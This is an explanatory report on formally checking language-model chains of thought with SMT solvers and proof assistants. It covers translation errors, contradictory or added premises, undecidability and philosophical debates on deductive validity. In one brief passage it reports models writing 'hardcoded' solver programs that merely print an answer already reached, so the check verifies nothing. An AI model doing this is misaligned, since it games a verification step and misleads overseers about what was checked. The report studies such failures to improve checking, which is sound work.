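# Automated logical checking of language model reasoning, and how much of that reasoning it reaches

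## Written reasoning and formal checks: the basic terms

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Automated logical checking translates the chain of thought into formal logic and uses software to test whether each step follows from what came before. Researchers have tried it on problems including logic puzzles, tax law and biomedical questions. The value of such a check depends on what passing it establishes and how much of the model's reasoning is tested.

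*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved problem with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the solved problem included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Developers have since trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought by default.

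A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Wei and his colleagues read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer to a maths problem. Forty-eight were sound, and two reached the answer by coincidence. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 had to work out how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The correct working is 50% minus 25%, which gives 25%. GPT-3.5 counted two faces above 3 (there are three) and three pairs of even numbers out of 36 (there are nine), subtracted 1/12 from 1/3, and also got 25%.

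One could ask a second language model to check the chain. Ling and his colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, on 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each of six datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT correctly identified at least 96% of the valid chains but at most 6% of the flawed ones, so it approved nearly everything. It did better when it judged one step at a time and was given only the premises that step needed.

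Newer judges are much better than that, but they still tend to accept steps that leave out a needed premise. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic verdicts on single reasoning steps with human ones. Three language-model judges agreed with the humans on 77% to 87% of steps, and a checker that translated the steps and ran a theorem prover agreed on 98% to 99%. The comparison somewhat favors the prover, because the team generated the puzzles from logical formulas, which makes them easier to translate back than ordinary prose, and because the human annotators were co-authors. In one solution, a step needed a rule and two facts but cited only the facts. The prover rejected the step, but the judges passed it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

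*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports the same habit on a larger scale. Judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which the experimenters had deleted a required computation. But the experimenters had asked the judges whether the answer follows, not whether every step is written out, and a reader who can restore the missing step may reasonably say yes. The result therefore shows that judges fill gaps, not that they accept bad logic. A logical test fills no gaps, which makes it attractive but also causes most of its problems, as discussed below.

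### Premises, entailment, validity, consistency and truth

Here is a short argument. Every bus that stops at the station goes to the harbour. The number 7 stops at the station. So the number 7 goes to the harbour.

The first two sentences are the premises and the last is the conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are all true. A case is any way things could be, however unlikely. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, write this as $A \models B$, meaning that every model that satisfies all the formulas in $A$ also satisfies $B$. ("Model" here is the logician's word for a case, not a language model.) An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, as those of the bus argument do.

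If the city moves the number 7 bus to another street and it no longer stops at the station, the second premise becomes false. The argument is still valid, because validity depends only on whether the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. The conclusion might be true anyway, if the bus reaches the harbour by its new route.

Swapping the second premise of the original argument with its conclusion makes the argument invalid. It then reads: every bus that stops at the station goes to the harbour; the number 7 goes to the harbour; so the number 7 stops at the station. All three sentences may be true of the actual town, but the argument is still invalid because the premises could be true and the conclusion false. This would happen if the number 7 ran along the coast to the harbour without passing the station. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 made this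 mistake when it inferred that a man held a student visa because he needed a work authorisation that holders of that visa need.

Without its first premise, the original argument becomes: the number 7 stops at the station, so it goes to the harbour. Anyone who knows the town will accept this, but the remaining premise does not entail the conclusion. The two are merely consistent, meaning that both can be true. It is also consistent with the premise that the bus is red. The argument now has an unstated premise, an assumption that it needs but does not state.

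If we add a third premise to the original two, that the number 7 does not go to the harbour, the premises become inconsistent, because no case makes all three true. By the definition above, they then entail every statement, including the original conclusion and its opposite, because there is no case in which the premises are all true and the statement is false. A checker has to guard against this. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a recent step-by-step checker, separately tests whether the premises of a step can all be true together.

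### What the software takes in and gives back

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of formulas, which may include arithmetic, and checks whether they can all be true together. Z3, from Microsoft, is the usual choice in this literature. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives small examples. For $x + y = 3$ and $x - y = 1$, the solver returns the assignment $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, which makes both true. For $x = y + 1$ and $y = x + 1$, it reports that the formulas are unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make both true. The solver can also return an error if a formula breaks the grammar, or run out of time.

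A satisfiability solver can also test entailment by refutation, the method Hu and colleagues use for every step. To find out whether premises $\Phi$ entail a conclusion $q$, one gives the solver $\Phi$ together with the negation of $q$. If these are unsatisfiable, there is no case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, which is what entailment means. For the bus argument, the solver receives the rule about the station, the fact that the number 7 stops there, and the denial that it goes to the harbour. The rule and the fact imply that it does go to the harbour, which contradicts the denial, so the entailment holds. For the version with premise and conclusion exchanged, the solver finds a satisfying assignment, which in effect describes the coastal bus, so the entailment fails.

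A second query, with $q$ itself in place of its negation, shows whether the premises contradict the step. If both queries are satisfiable, the premises neither entail the step nor rule it out. The solver may also reach no verdict. *LogicTrack* gives undecided steps partial credit because such a step may be beyond what the solver can decide without being logically wrong.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, instead takes in a formal statement together with a proof of it, and accepts the proof only if every step obeys its rules. If `h1` names the rule about buses and `h2` names the fact about the number 7, then a complete Lean proof of the conclusion is `h1 seven h2`, which applies the rule to the number 7 and then supplies the fact. Lean has some automatic search, but a person or another program has to find any difficult proof. If the assistant rejects a proof, the statement may still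 be true and may have another proof.

Neither program takes English as input, so the reasoning must first be turned into formulas. This is done by autoformalization, which is machine translation from ordinary language into a formal one. A language model now usually does the translating, so a solver-based checker usually still relies on a language model, but to translate the step rather than to judge it.

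An example from Olausson and colleagues' error analysis shows what can go wrong there. The premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book "Walden". The conclusion is that Harry gains knowledge. The theorem prover (Prover9, which returns True, False or Uncertain) returned Uncertain. They explain that the prover's input did not include the fact that Harry is a person. The argument needs this premise but leaves it unstated. But the formulas in the abbreviated version they print also omit that "Walden" is a book, which the English sentence does state. This second omission is the translator's error rather than a gap in the argument. Someone who saw only the verdict could not tell the two apart.

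### From solving problems to checking written steps

Before 2022, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Chain-of-thought prompting made written steps common, and in 2023 three groups attached solvers to language models. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the model translates the problem into one of four symbolic languages, and a matching solver works out the answer. *LINC* uses first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and takes a majority vote over ten translations, while *SatLM* uses the solver Z3. In all three, the solver finds the answer, so there is no chain of thought to check. Ling's group checked written steps that same year, but used a language model to do it. Later, *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translated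 each step of an existing chain and tested it with Z3. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) and *LogicTrack* run the test while the model is still writing, so that it can use the result in what it writes next. The newest system, *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), partly returns to the earlier design, since its models reason directly in solver code and query Z3 over several turns.

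The change of purpose affects how to read the results. A 2023 pipeline that mistranslates a problem often gets the answer wrong, which lowers its accuracy score. If a checker mistranslates a step, it returns a wrong verdict on the reasoning, but the answer may still be correct, so the error may not show up in the score for answers.

### The computation, the text and the formula

The computation inside the model, which is a very large amount of arithmetic, is different from the text the model writes, and that text is different from its formal version. The solver receives only the formal version.

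Translation faithfulness means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original sentence. The "Walden" formulas are not faithful because they lose part of the sentence's meaning. A solver cannot detect this because it does not have the original sentence to compare them with. Ye and colleagues claim correctness only "with respect to the parsed specification", and Ganguly's group measures the quality of its solver programs separately because a solver can run a program successfully even if the program mistranslates the text.

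Written reasoning is causally faithful if it reflects the computation that led the model to its answer. In the die example, GPT-3.5 may have made two counting errors that happened to cancel, or some part of the network may have already determined the answer of 25% before the model wrote text leading to it. The text is consistent with both explanations, so even a perfect translation of it would not show which is right. That requires experiments on the model. Wei's group recognised this difficulty from the start, describing the chain of thought as an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour but adding in the same sentence that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

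The literature also uses "faithful" in other senses, which causes confusion. Pan's group calls reasoning unfaithful when the conclusion does not follow from the chain before it, which is a failure of entailment. A chain can entail its conclusion and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's reasoning that a formal check can reach. The term is useful only if we define the total from which that share is taken. Reasoning can go unchecked at three points.

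A language model may not write down every inference behind its answer. In this report, coverage is the share of those inferences that appears in the text. Nobody can count this directly because the arithmetic inside a network is not divided into inferences, so estimates have to come from experiments.

The text a model writes may be hard to translate into a formal language. Here, coverage means the share of that text that a translator can put into the formal language. Ling and his co-authors mention moral reasoning and the word "likely" as examples of what program code represents badly. The fragments of logic that solvers handle are also poorly suited to them. Coverage depends heavily on the subject, since a sentence about tax thresholds is far easier to translate into arithmetic than a sentence about what a witness probably meant.

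A step may also translate well but not follow from what came before, because it relies on an unstated premise. At this stage, coverage is the share of translated steps that follow without added premises. The bus argument without its rule fails this check, though it is fine as everyday reasoning.

The three shares are in different units (inference, text, steps), and one can be high while another is low, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful single figure. For example, a model could write clear sentences that translate without loss but leave out the one inference that decided its answer.

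Many published results count whole chains rather than individual steps. Ling's group defines a chain as valid only if every step in it is valid, and a pass rate in this sense is the share of chains in which the checker accepts every step. This rate falls quickly as chains get longer, so it can be low even when the checker accepts most steps. If each step had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, a ten-step chain would pass about 35% of the time.

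*LogicTrack* reports the proportion of steps that its solver verifies. For each step, the model lists the background assumptions that the step relies on, such as that a father is a parent, and the solver receives these along with the premises. A language model then judges whether the assumptions are acceptable. This is a sensible way to handle ordinary prose, but a verified step may follow only with the help of these assumptions, so the reported proportion is not the share of steps that follow from the written text alone.

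## What a passed check proves

When a solver accepts a step, it has established that the step's formal translation, $q$, follows from the list of formal premises, $\Phi$ (written $\Phi \models q$). If every formula in $\Phi$ is true, then so is $q$. This guarantee does not cover the English sentence, and it gives no reason to believe the formulas in $\Phi$, even when some of them are earlier steps of the same chain.

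A checker that tests each step on its own can accept a step that relies on a rejected one. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) had language models write a proof as a list of claims, each citing the premises and earlier claims it relied on, and then ran a theorem prover on every claim separately. In one proof, a model claimed that if Subway has a rating above 9, then Yelp recommends it. The prover rejected the claim because the cited premise was about restaurants and no premise stated that Subway is one. The model later used the rejected claim to conclude that Yelp does recommend Subway. The prover accepted this step, correctly, because it follows from the claims cited. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 12.8% of accepted claims cited a rejected one. The last line of a chain is therefore proved from the original premises only if every step it draws on has also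 passed.

### Four ways to reach a false conclusion

A passed check shows that the original English sentence is true only if the formulas mean what the sentences mean, the premises are true, the solver is right, and someone reports its result correctly. Any of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

An invalid step can pass the check if it is translated into formal logic incorrectly. For example, a courier sends a parcel by air only if it is insured, and a model concludes that a parcel will go by air because it is insured. This step is invalid because the rule makes insurance necessary for air freight but not sufficient. If the translator renders "only if" as "if", the formal rule becomes $\text{insured} \to \text{air}$, and the step passes. The parcel may still go by road, even though the English premises are true and the solver has made no mistake.

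*Premises.* The courier sends every parcel over 20 kilograms by road, and the model's notes give the weight as 23 kilograms. It follows that the parcel goes by road. But the scale was faulty, the parcel weighs 19 kilograms, and it goes by air. (Premises may also be merely probable, and then the conclusion is not certain either.)

*Solver.* A bug in the solver can let a wrong step pass. If the premises give a price as $3 + 2 \times 4$, a solver that forgot to multiply by 2 would accept a step that puts it at 7. Real solvers have had bugs of roughly this kind. *Once4All* (2025), an automated search for bugs in the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5, found that cvc5's finite-field arithmetic added certain constants without multiplying them by their coefficients, and so gave wrong solutions. The search produced 43 confirmed bugs, some of them crashes, and developers had fixed 40 by publication. *Typed Template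 Fuzzing* (2026) reports a formula mixing whole numbers with a cosine that Z3 wrongly called satisfiable. Checkers of written reasoning rarely need cosines or finite fields, so the solver's correctness is probably the least worrying of the four conditions. It is also the easiest to check, because a solver can print its refutation for a separate, simpler program to verify. The cvc5 tutorial page *SMT Solver Outputs* shows such a refutation for the argument that Socrates is mortal.

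In an entailment test, "unsatisfiable" means the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose the solver returns it for the courier's rule, a correct weight of 23 kilograms and the denial that the parcel goes by road. This result shows that the parcel must go by road, but a language model putting it into words could misreport it as showing that the parcel cannot go by road.

### One test worked by hand

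Feng and colleagues illustrate their checker with a question about whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for benefits. Charlie was born in 2005, and the chain of thought states that he is at most 18 years old in 2023. The checker supplies a premise from common sense: a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Write $b$ for Charlie's year of birth and $a$ for his age in 2023. The solver receives the two premises and the negation of the claim:

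$$b = 2005, \qquad a \le 2023 - b, \qquad a > 18.$$

Substituting the first into the second gives $a \le 18$. No number is both at most 18 and greater than 18, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the premises entail the claim.

Now suppose the chain had put Charlie's age at 15 or less. The negation is $a > 15$, and $a = 17$ satisfies it along with both premises. The solver answers "satisfiable", so the premises do not entail the claim, and 17 is a counterexample. A second query tests whether the premises contradict the claim by combining them with the claim itself, $a \le 15$. The value $a = 10$ satisfies all three, so the premises do not contradict the claim.

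Feng and colleagues' checker would not report a contradiction here, although they write that it would. Their formalized premise sets only an upper limit on age. A contradiction also requires a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one. With that limit, Charlie is at least 17, which contradicts the claim that he is at most 15. Readers supply the lower limit without noticing, and Feng and colleagues presumably did the same.

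*SymDiag* (2026) describes a checker that runs both kinds of test. It rejects a step that introduces a contradiction or that the premises do not entail. It can also return a counterexample, such as $a = 17$, so the user can see which possibility the reasoning left open.

### Consistency is much weaker than entailment

A checker that only looked for contradictions would have passed the claim that Charlie is at most 15. If a model labels ten claims true or false, and the claims are logically independent, meaning that no combination of labels is contradictory, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. Only one is correct, but the checker would pass all of them, including the one that gets every claim wrong.

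Ten true-or-false claims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and premises reduce that number. If a premise states that claims 1 and 2 are either both true or both false, 512 combinations remain. An entailment check passes a full set of ten answers only if the premises rule out every other combination.

Ganguly and colleagues distinguish the same two ways their models use Z3. A model can submit the premises with its proposed answer and check for "satisfiable", or submit them with the negated answer and check for "unsatisfiable". The first way works for a puzzle about who lives in which house, because the puzzle asks for an arrangement that satisfies all the clues. For a question about what follows from some rules, it shows only that the answer does not contradict them. After training, the share of solver calls that returned "unsatisfiable" rose from 12.3% to 35.3% in the smallest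 model and from 25.0% to 49.1% in the largest. Ganguly and colleagues take this as a move toward real proof. That is plausible, but a model can also get "unsatisfiable" by ruling out a wrong option or by writing premises that contradict each other.

### Contradictory premises

If the premises contradict each other, they entail every statement, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for any step it tests. A checker that relies on this result alone then records a successful proof.

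Canoğlu and Qara found this happening often. Their system also used the prover when the language model answered "uncertain". The prover tried to prove the hypothesis and then its negation, and the system changed the answer to match whichever it proved first. This changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the formal premises contradicted each other, so the prover could have proved anything. Because the system tried the hypothesis first, all 41 answers became "true".

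One of these problems contains the rule that people can express themselves if they either think outside the box or bring joy to adults. Michelle thinks outside the box but cannot express herself. The "either ... or" is meant as one but not both, so the premises are consistent if Michelle also brings joy to adults, because the rule then does not apply to her. The translator wrote an ordinary "or", which allows both. Under that translation, the rule implies that Michelle can express herself, which contradicts the premise that she cannot. From this contradiction the prover derived that Michelle is creative, when the correct answer is that she is not.

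Another 28 of the changed answers rested on contradictory premises but happened to be right. On ProverQA, the set of generated puzzles from which Michelle comes, if the system had refused to change an answer when the premises were contradictory, 96.4% of its remaining changes would have been correct. But this safeguard would also have lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points by discarding 27 answers that were right by luck, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out.

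The safeguard is to test first whether the premises are consistent on their own, and Ganguly and colleagues count a claim as entailed only if its premises pass that test. A checker that already tests the premises with both $q$ and $\neg q$ needs no extra query, because the premises are contradictory if both results are "unsatisfiable". *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) claims that the law of excluded middle makes this result impossible. The law guarantees that either $q$ or $\neg q$ is true in every case, but there is no case in which contradictory premises are all true.

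With a theorem prover or proof assistant, one can instead test for contradictory premises by changing the goal. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) replaces the conclusion with "False" and looks for a proof, which exists only if the premises contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces the goal with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the existing proof still works. A formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this second check. Its translation back into ordinary language had looked faithful, even though two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other.

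### Premises that make any step pass

Written reasoning leaves out so much that most checkers add premises, as Feng and colleagues did with the rule about age. If a checker can add any premise, every step passes, because for any premises $\Phi$ and conclusion $q$, it can add "if $\Phi$, then $q$". For example, "the number 7 bus is late" does not follow from "the street is wet", but it does once the checker adds "if the street is wet, the number 7 bus is late".

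Testing the added premise for consistency does not solve the problem. $\Phi$ and "if $\Phi$, then $q$" are both true exactly when $\Phi$ and $q$ are both true, so the added premise is consistent with $\Phi$ whenever $q$ is. A checker that accepts any added premise consistent with $\Phi$ will therefore pass every step whose conclusion is consistent with $\Phi$. It reports entailment but has only checked consistency, and all 1,024 combinations of the ten independent claims pass again.

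The checker therefore has to keep added premises separate from the given ones, show them to the user, and find support for each outside the chain of thought. Feng and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a premise attributed to a document is really in it, and whether a common-sense premise is acceptable. They give "the sky is purple" as an example of a premise the model should reject. In their benefits example, the first step states that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the checker supports it by adding an identical premise. This is legitimate because the question states those facts, but the solver's check adds no support, since any statement entails itself. All the support comes from a language model's comparison of the premise with the question.

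Added premises are easier to judge if they are general. A judge can test the rule "a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth" on other people. But the premise "if Charlie was born in 2005, he is at most 18 in 2023" covers only one case, so judging it is the same task as judging the original step.

A related problem arises when a model writes a whole program for the solver. The model may work out the answer in its own text and then write a program that only prints it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) calls such programs hardcoded and points out that the formalization then adds no guarantee. The program runs without error, but the solver has not tested the answer.

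### What solvers cannot decide

Even with perfect formulas, a solver may not be able to determine whether an argument is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every argument in first-order logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the premises entail the conclusion. Otherwise, it may run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a search that is still running will ever end.

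Microsoft's guide to Z3 calls the solver a decision procedure only for formulas without quantifiers ("for all", "there is") in the theories it supports. For formulas with quantifiers, Z3 tries particular instances of the general rules, which often works but not always. A solver that can't decide a formula returns "unknown", which isn't evidence against the reasoning step. According to cvc5's tutorial, "unknown" can mean that the solver's method is incomplete for that class of problem or that the solver ran out of time or memory.

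Ganguly and colleagues limited each Z3 call to 30 seconds. With their fully trained models, between 0.1% and 0.4% of calls ended without a verdict, while between 5.5% and 19.0% ended in an error. On benchmark problems, then, undecidability is a much smaller problem than badly written formulas. It could matter more for reasoning that needs many general rules at once.

A less expressive language avoids the limit. Propositional logic, which has only whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", is decidable, since a program can check every row of the truth table (1,024 rows for ten statements). But it cannot express "every bus", so the rule about buses that stop at the station has to become a separate sentence for each bus. Linear arithmetic without quantifiers is also decidable, and it can handle Charlie's age if the translator writes the age rule for Charlie in 2023 instead of for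 everyone in every year. The translator therefore has to choose in advance which instances the argument will need. If the translator leaves one out, the solver rejects the step, and the result looks the same as for an invalid step.

Undecidability also weakens the safeguard against contradictory premises. A proof of "False" shows that the premises are contradictory, but failing to find one does not show that they are consistent. Showing consistency requires an example that satisfies all the premises. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to formalize a result in geometry. Lean accepts the proofs, but the formal definitions might describe no geometric object, which would make the theorems vacuously true. The paper therefore ranks the formal construction of known examples, called Wolf spaces, among its most important remaining goals.

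### Formalization, decision and narration

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, give a compact model of the whole process, from the user's question to the answer the user reads:

$$\text{question} \xrightarrow{\;F\;} \varphi \xrightarrow{\;D\;} (v, c) \xrightarrow{\;N\;} \text{answer}$$

A language model first turns the question into a formula $\varphi$ (formalization, $F$). A solver then returns a verdict $v$, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", with a certificate $c$ that another program can check (decision, $D$). Finally, a language model turns the verdict into an answer in ordinary language (narration, $N$). A fixed rule $\rho$ gives the answer that each verdict should produce. For an entailment question, $\rho$ maps "unsatisfiable" to "holds" and "satisfiable" to "fails".

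Their first lemma states that $\rho(v)$ is the true answer if the formula and the rule $\rho$ are faithful to the question and the solver decides correctly. The three-line proof mainly serves to make these assumptions explicit. They do not treat the truth of the premises as a separate stage, so a question about the world needs the further assumption that its premises are true. Their definition of faithful formalization is also weaker than translation faithfulness. It requires only that the formula get the same verdict as the intended one, so a mistranslation that doesn't change the verdict counts as faithful.

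The certificate can only secure the middle stage. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is an assignment of values, which a program can check clause by clause. For an unsatisfiable one, it is a refutation that starts from parts of $\varphi$. The checking program takes the formula, the verdict and the certificate as input, but not the user's question or the final answer. The certificate would therefore be just as valid if the question had been about something else or the answer had stated the opposite. The same limit applies to proof assistants such as Lean, which certifies a theorem but not the paragraph in which a model explains it.

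Narration seems fairly reliable under ordinary conditions. When Huang and Deng gave five small open models a verdict to report, with nothing in the prompt to mislead them, four always reported it correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. But these were yes-or-no verdicts on short formulas, and a long explanation leaves more room for error. For yes-or-no questions, a simple fix is to have an ordinary program compute $\rho(v)$ and print it, so that no language model states the conclusion, though any explanation around it remains unchecked.

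No such fix exists for formalization. Ganguly and colleagues state that no automatic check can certify that a formula preserves the meaning of a text, in part because even the equivalence of two formulas is undecidable in first-order logic. In translation, only one of the two things being compared is a formula. *FOL-Proof* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It uses fixed rules to derive a second formula from a grammatical analysis of the sentence, then tests whether that formula is equivalent to the language model's. Its certificate records the grammatical analysis, the reading it selected and the assumptions it made. The certificate is also conditional, since it holds only if the writer meant the sentence as the grammar parsed it.

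## Good reasoning that is not deductively valid

Few people would object to the inference "it is raining, so the streets will be wet", but a solver given only "it is raining" rejects it, because a covered street can stay dry in the rain. Some philosophers treat the inference as a deduction with an unstated premise, "if it is raining, the streets will be wet". If they are right about all such cases, formal checking could in principle reach all good reasoning, provided someone finds the premises. Others think that the inference is good as it stands and that logicians invent the premise, which would mean that some good reasoning has no deductive form.

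### Supplying the premise

The philosopher Leo Groarke holds that we should understand every argument as an attempt at a deductive one. He adds the premise "no politicians can be trusted" to the argument "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted". Shecaira (2018), in *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, objects that few reasonable speakers believe anything so sweeping. Shecaira imagines a friend questioning the speaker, who narrows the premise until it covers only politicians near an election, speaking on matters tied to their party's agenda. The speaker probably had no precise rule in mind at the start.

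Shecaira still gives what may be the best case for supplying an argument's missing premises. A terse argument can leave a doubtful listener unable to say what is wrong with it, or win over a listener who would have rejected its unstated assumption. Requiring the speaker to state premises that entail the conclusion exposes that assumption. This is a good reason to write arguments out deductively even if people do not think in deductions.

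Bermejo-Luque (2020) points out in *What is Wrong with Deductivism?* that Groarke's method can also make any argument deductively valid. For example, someone might argue that John is at home because his car is in front of his home. The car's location does not entail this, but a deductivist can add the premise "if his car is there, then presumably he is at home" and conclude that presumably he is. As with checkers that may add any premise, we therefore learn nothing about a particular argument when the method makes it valid.

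The word "presumably" creates another problem. If we learn that John left by train this morning, we would no longer say that he is presumably at home, but the two premises still entail it. Either the added premise was false all along, although it seemed fine before we learned about the train, or "presumably" means "judging by the car alone". In the second case, the conclusion is still true, but it no longer helps anyone find John.

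Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, raises a different difficulty. If premises $\Phi$ and an added premise $r$ together entail $q$, then $r$ alone entails "if $\Phi$, then $q$". That conditional is therefore the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, but people usually seem to rely on something more general. For example, someone might argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind this argument might cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, or anything no more dangerous than some legal thing. It might also be about social status in general, with legality as one example. Hitchcock thinks there is no fact about which of these rules the argument assumes. He would ask instead whether we have good reason to accept any of them.

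He also tested whether such rules are easy to find. He randomly sampled 50 arguments from books in a university library and could state a general rule for each of 49. He did the classifying himself. The result supports both sides, since a deductivist could add each of the 49 rules as a premise.

### Inferences that depend on content

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called it a "received dogma" that the inference from rain to wet streets has a missing premise. He and his follower Robert Brandom call such inferences material, because they are good in virtue of what their words mean or describe rather than their logical form. Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* gives two examples. One infers from Pittsburgh being west of Princeton that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and the other infers from visible lightning that there will be thunder soon. Brandom argues that accepting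 these inferences is part of understanding the words "west" and "lightning", so someone who could not draw the first would need to learn what "west" means rather than be given another premise.

Brandom's main argument is that material goodness is more basic than formal validity. He defines a formally valid inference as a good material inference that stays good however we replace its non-logical words. The bus argument passes this test, since it works just as well for trams and museums. The Pittsburgh argument fails it, because replacing its non-logical words can give "Pittsburgh is larger than Princeton, so Princeton is older than Pittsburgh", which is a bad inference. The definition assumes that we can already tell good inferences from bad ones, and Brandom sees no way to define material goodness in terms of formal validity.

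His two examples pose different problems for formal checking. "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" entails "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" by the definition given earlier, because there is no case in which the first is true and the second is false. A solver rejects the step only because it treats "west" and "east" as unrelated labels. Adding one general premise that connects the two words fixes this, and that premise has no exceptions. Lightning does not entail thunder, because the lightning may be too far away for the thunder to be heard.

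*Formal and Material Inference* (2020) presses this point against Brandom. It asks how to decide which words are logical, and suggests that a richer system, dependent type theory, might count such inferences as formal. The philosopher David Corfield also presses the point in *Brandom and material inference*. He considers the worry that reasoners would need countless premises, such as one stating that what is red all over is not green all over, and a similar one for every other pair of colours, and asks whether this worry comes only from the kind of logic Brandom has in mind. It probably does in this case, because a single statement that each surface has one colour replaces the whole list. No such statement covers the inference from rain to wet streets, because any short rule has exceptions.

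### Carroll's tortoise

Even in pure deduction, not everything that an argument relies on can be a premise. Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, shows this with an argument from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C in his notebook with the others, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He next needs E, which adds D to the list, and they are still adding premises months later, when they reach step 1,001.

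The new premises are all true, but they don't help the Tortoise because he never infers anything from them. To get from A, B and C to Z, he has to apply the rule that from "if P then Q" and P one may infer Q. If he writes the rule down as another premise, he still has to apply it to the longer list. A solver or proof assistant avoids this regress because its program applies the rules of inference to the formulas it receives.

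This does not show that any particular rule has to remain a rule. A logician can keep one or two rules, such as the one the Tortoise refuses to use, and state everything else as premises, including the rule about rain. Bermejo-Luque reports that the philosophers Trudy Govier and David Godden still cite Carroll against the added conditional, arguing that it plays a different role from the other premises. Héctor-Neri Castañeda and David Botting reply that a reconstruction is only a model for judging an argument, so it may give the conditional a role it did not have in anyone's mind. Their reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the reconstruction describes how people reason.

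### Toulmin's warrants

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed keeping the rule apart from the premises. In his example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and gives as evidence that Harry was born in Bermuda. Asked how this supports the claim, they answer that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin calls this answer a warrant, a rule that permits a step from one sort of fact to one sort of claim.

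*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) lists the six elements of Toulmin's scheme. Harry's birthplace is the datum and his nationality is the claim. The warrant connects the two, and its backing is the nationality laws. A qualifier such as "presumably" gives the strength of the step. The rebuttal lists the exceptions, here that Harry's parents may have been foreigners or that he may have become an American.

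The scheme shows the problem with turning this warrant into a premise, as a deductivist does. "Everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject" entails the claim about Harry, but it is false. Weakening it to "People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects" makes it true, but then the claim about Harry no longer follows. Adding the exceptions to the rule would help only if someone could list them all and knew that none applied to Harry.

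Toulmin thought that arguments in which the evidence already contains the conclusion were rare outside mathematics. He argued that even "all Jack's sisters have red hair, so his sister Anne does" is seldom one, because the speaker usually relies on having seen the sisters earlier, and Anne may have dyed her hair since. He used examples rather than a count, so his argument does not establish how rare such cases are.

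### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

An inference is defeasible if it is reasonable on the evidence but more evidence can overturn it. *Non-monotonic Logic* (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024) lists three common types. The first is induction, which goes from observed cases to further ones, such as inferring what the other sisters' hair is like from the hair of the sisters one has met. The second is inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals, such as inferring from John's car that he is at home. The third is inferring that something is true because an expert believes it. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, adds perception, such as believing that a wall is grey because it looks grey, though the lighting may be odd. He considers the view that good reasoning must be deductively valid "thoroughly discredited".

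These inferences cannot be turned into deductions by ruling out the exceptions first, because there is no complete list of exceptions to check. *Brandom's Account of Reasoning* (Schaefer, 2016) explains why, using Brandom's example of a match. A dry, well-made match will light if struck, but not in a very strong electromagnetic field. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, which keeps such fields out, it will light after all, unless someone has removed the oxygen. Whether the field is an exception therefore depends on the cage, and whether the cage matters depends on the oxygen.

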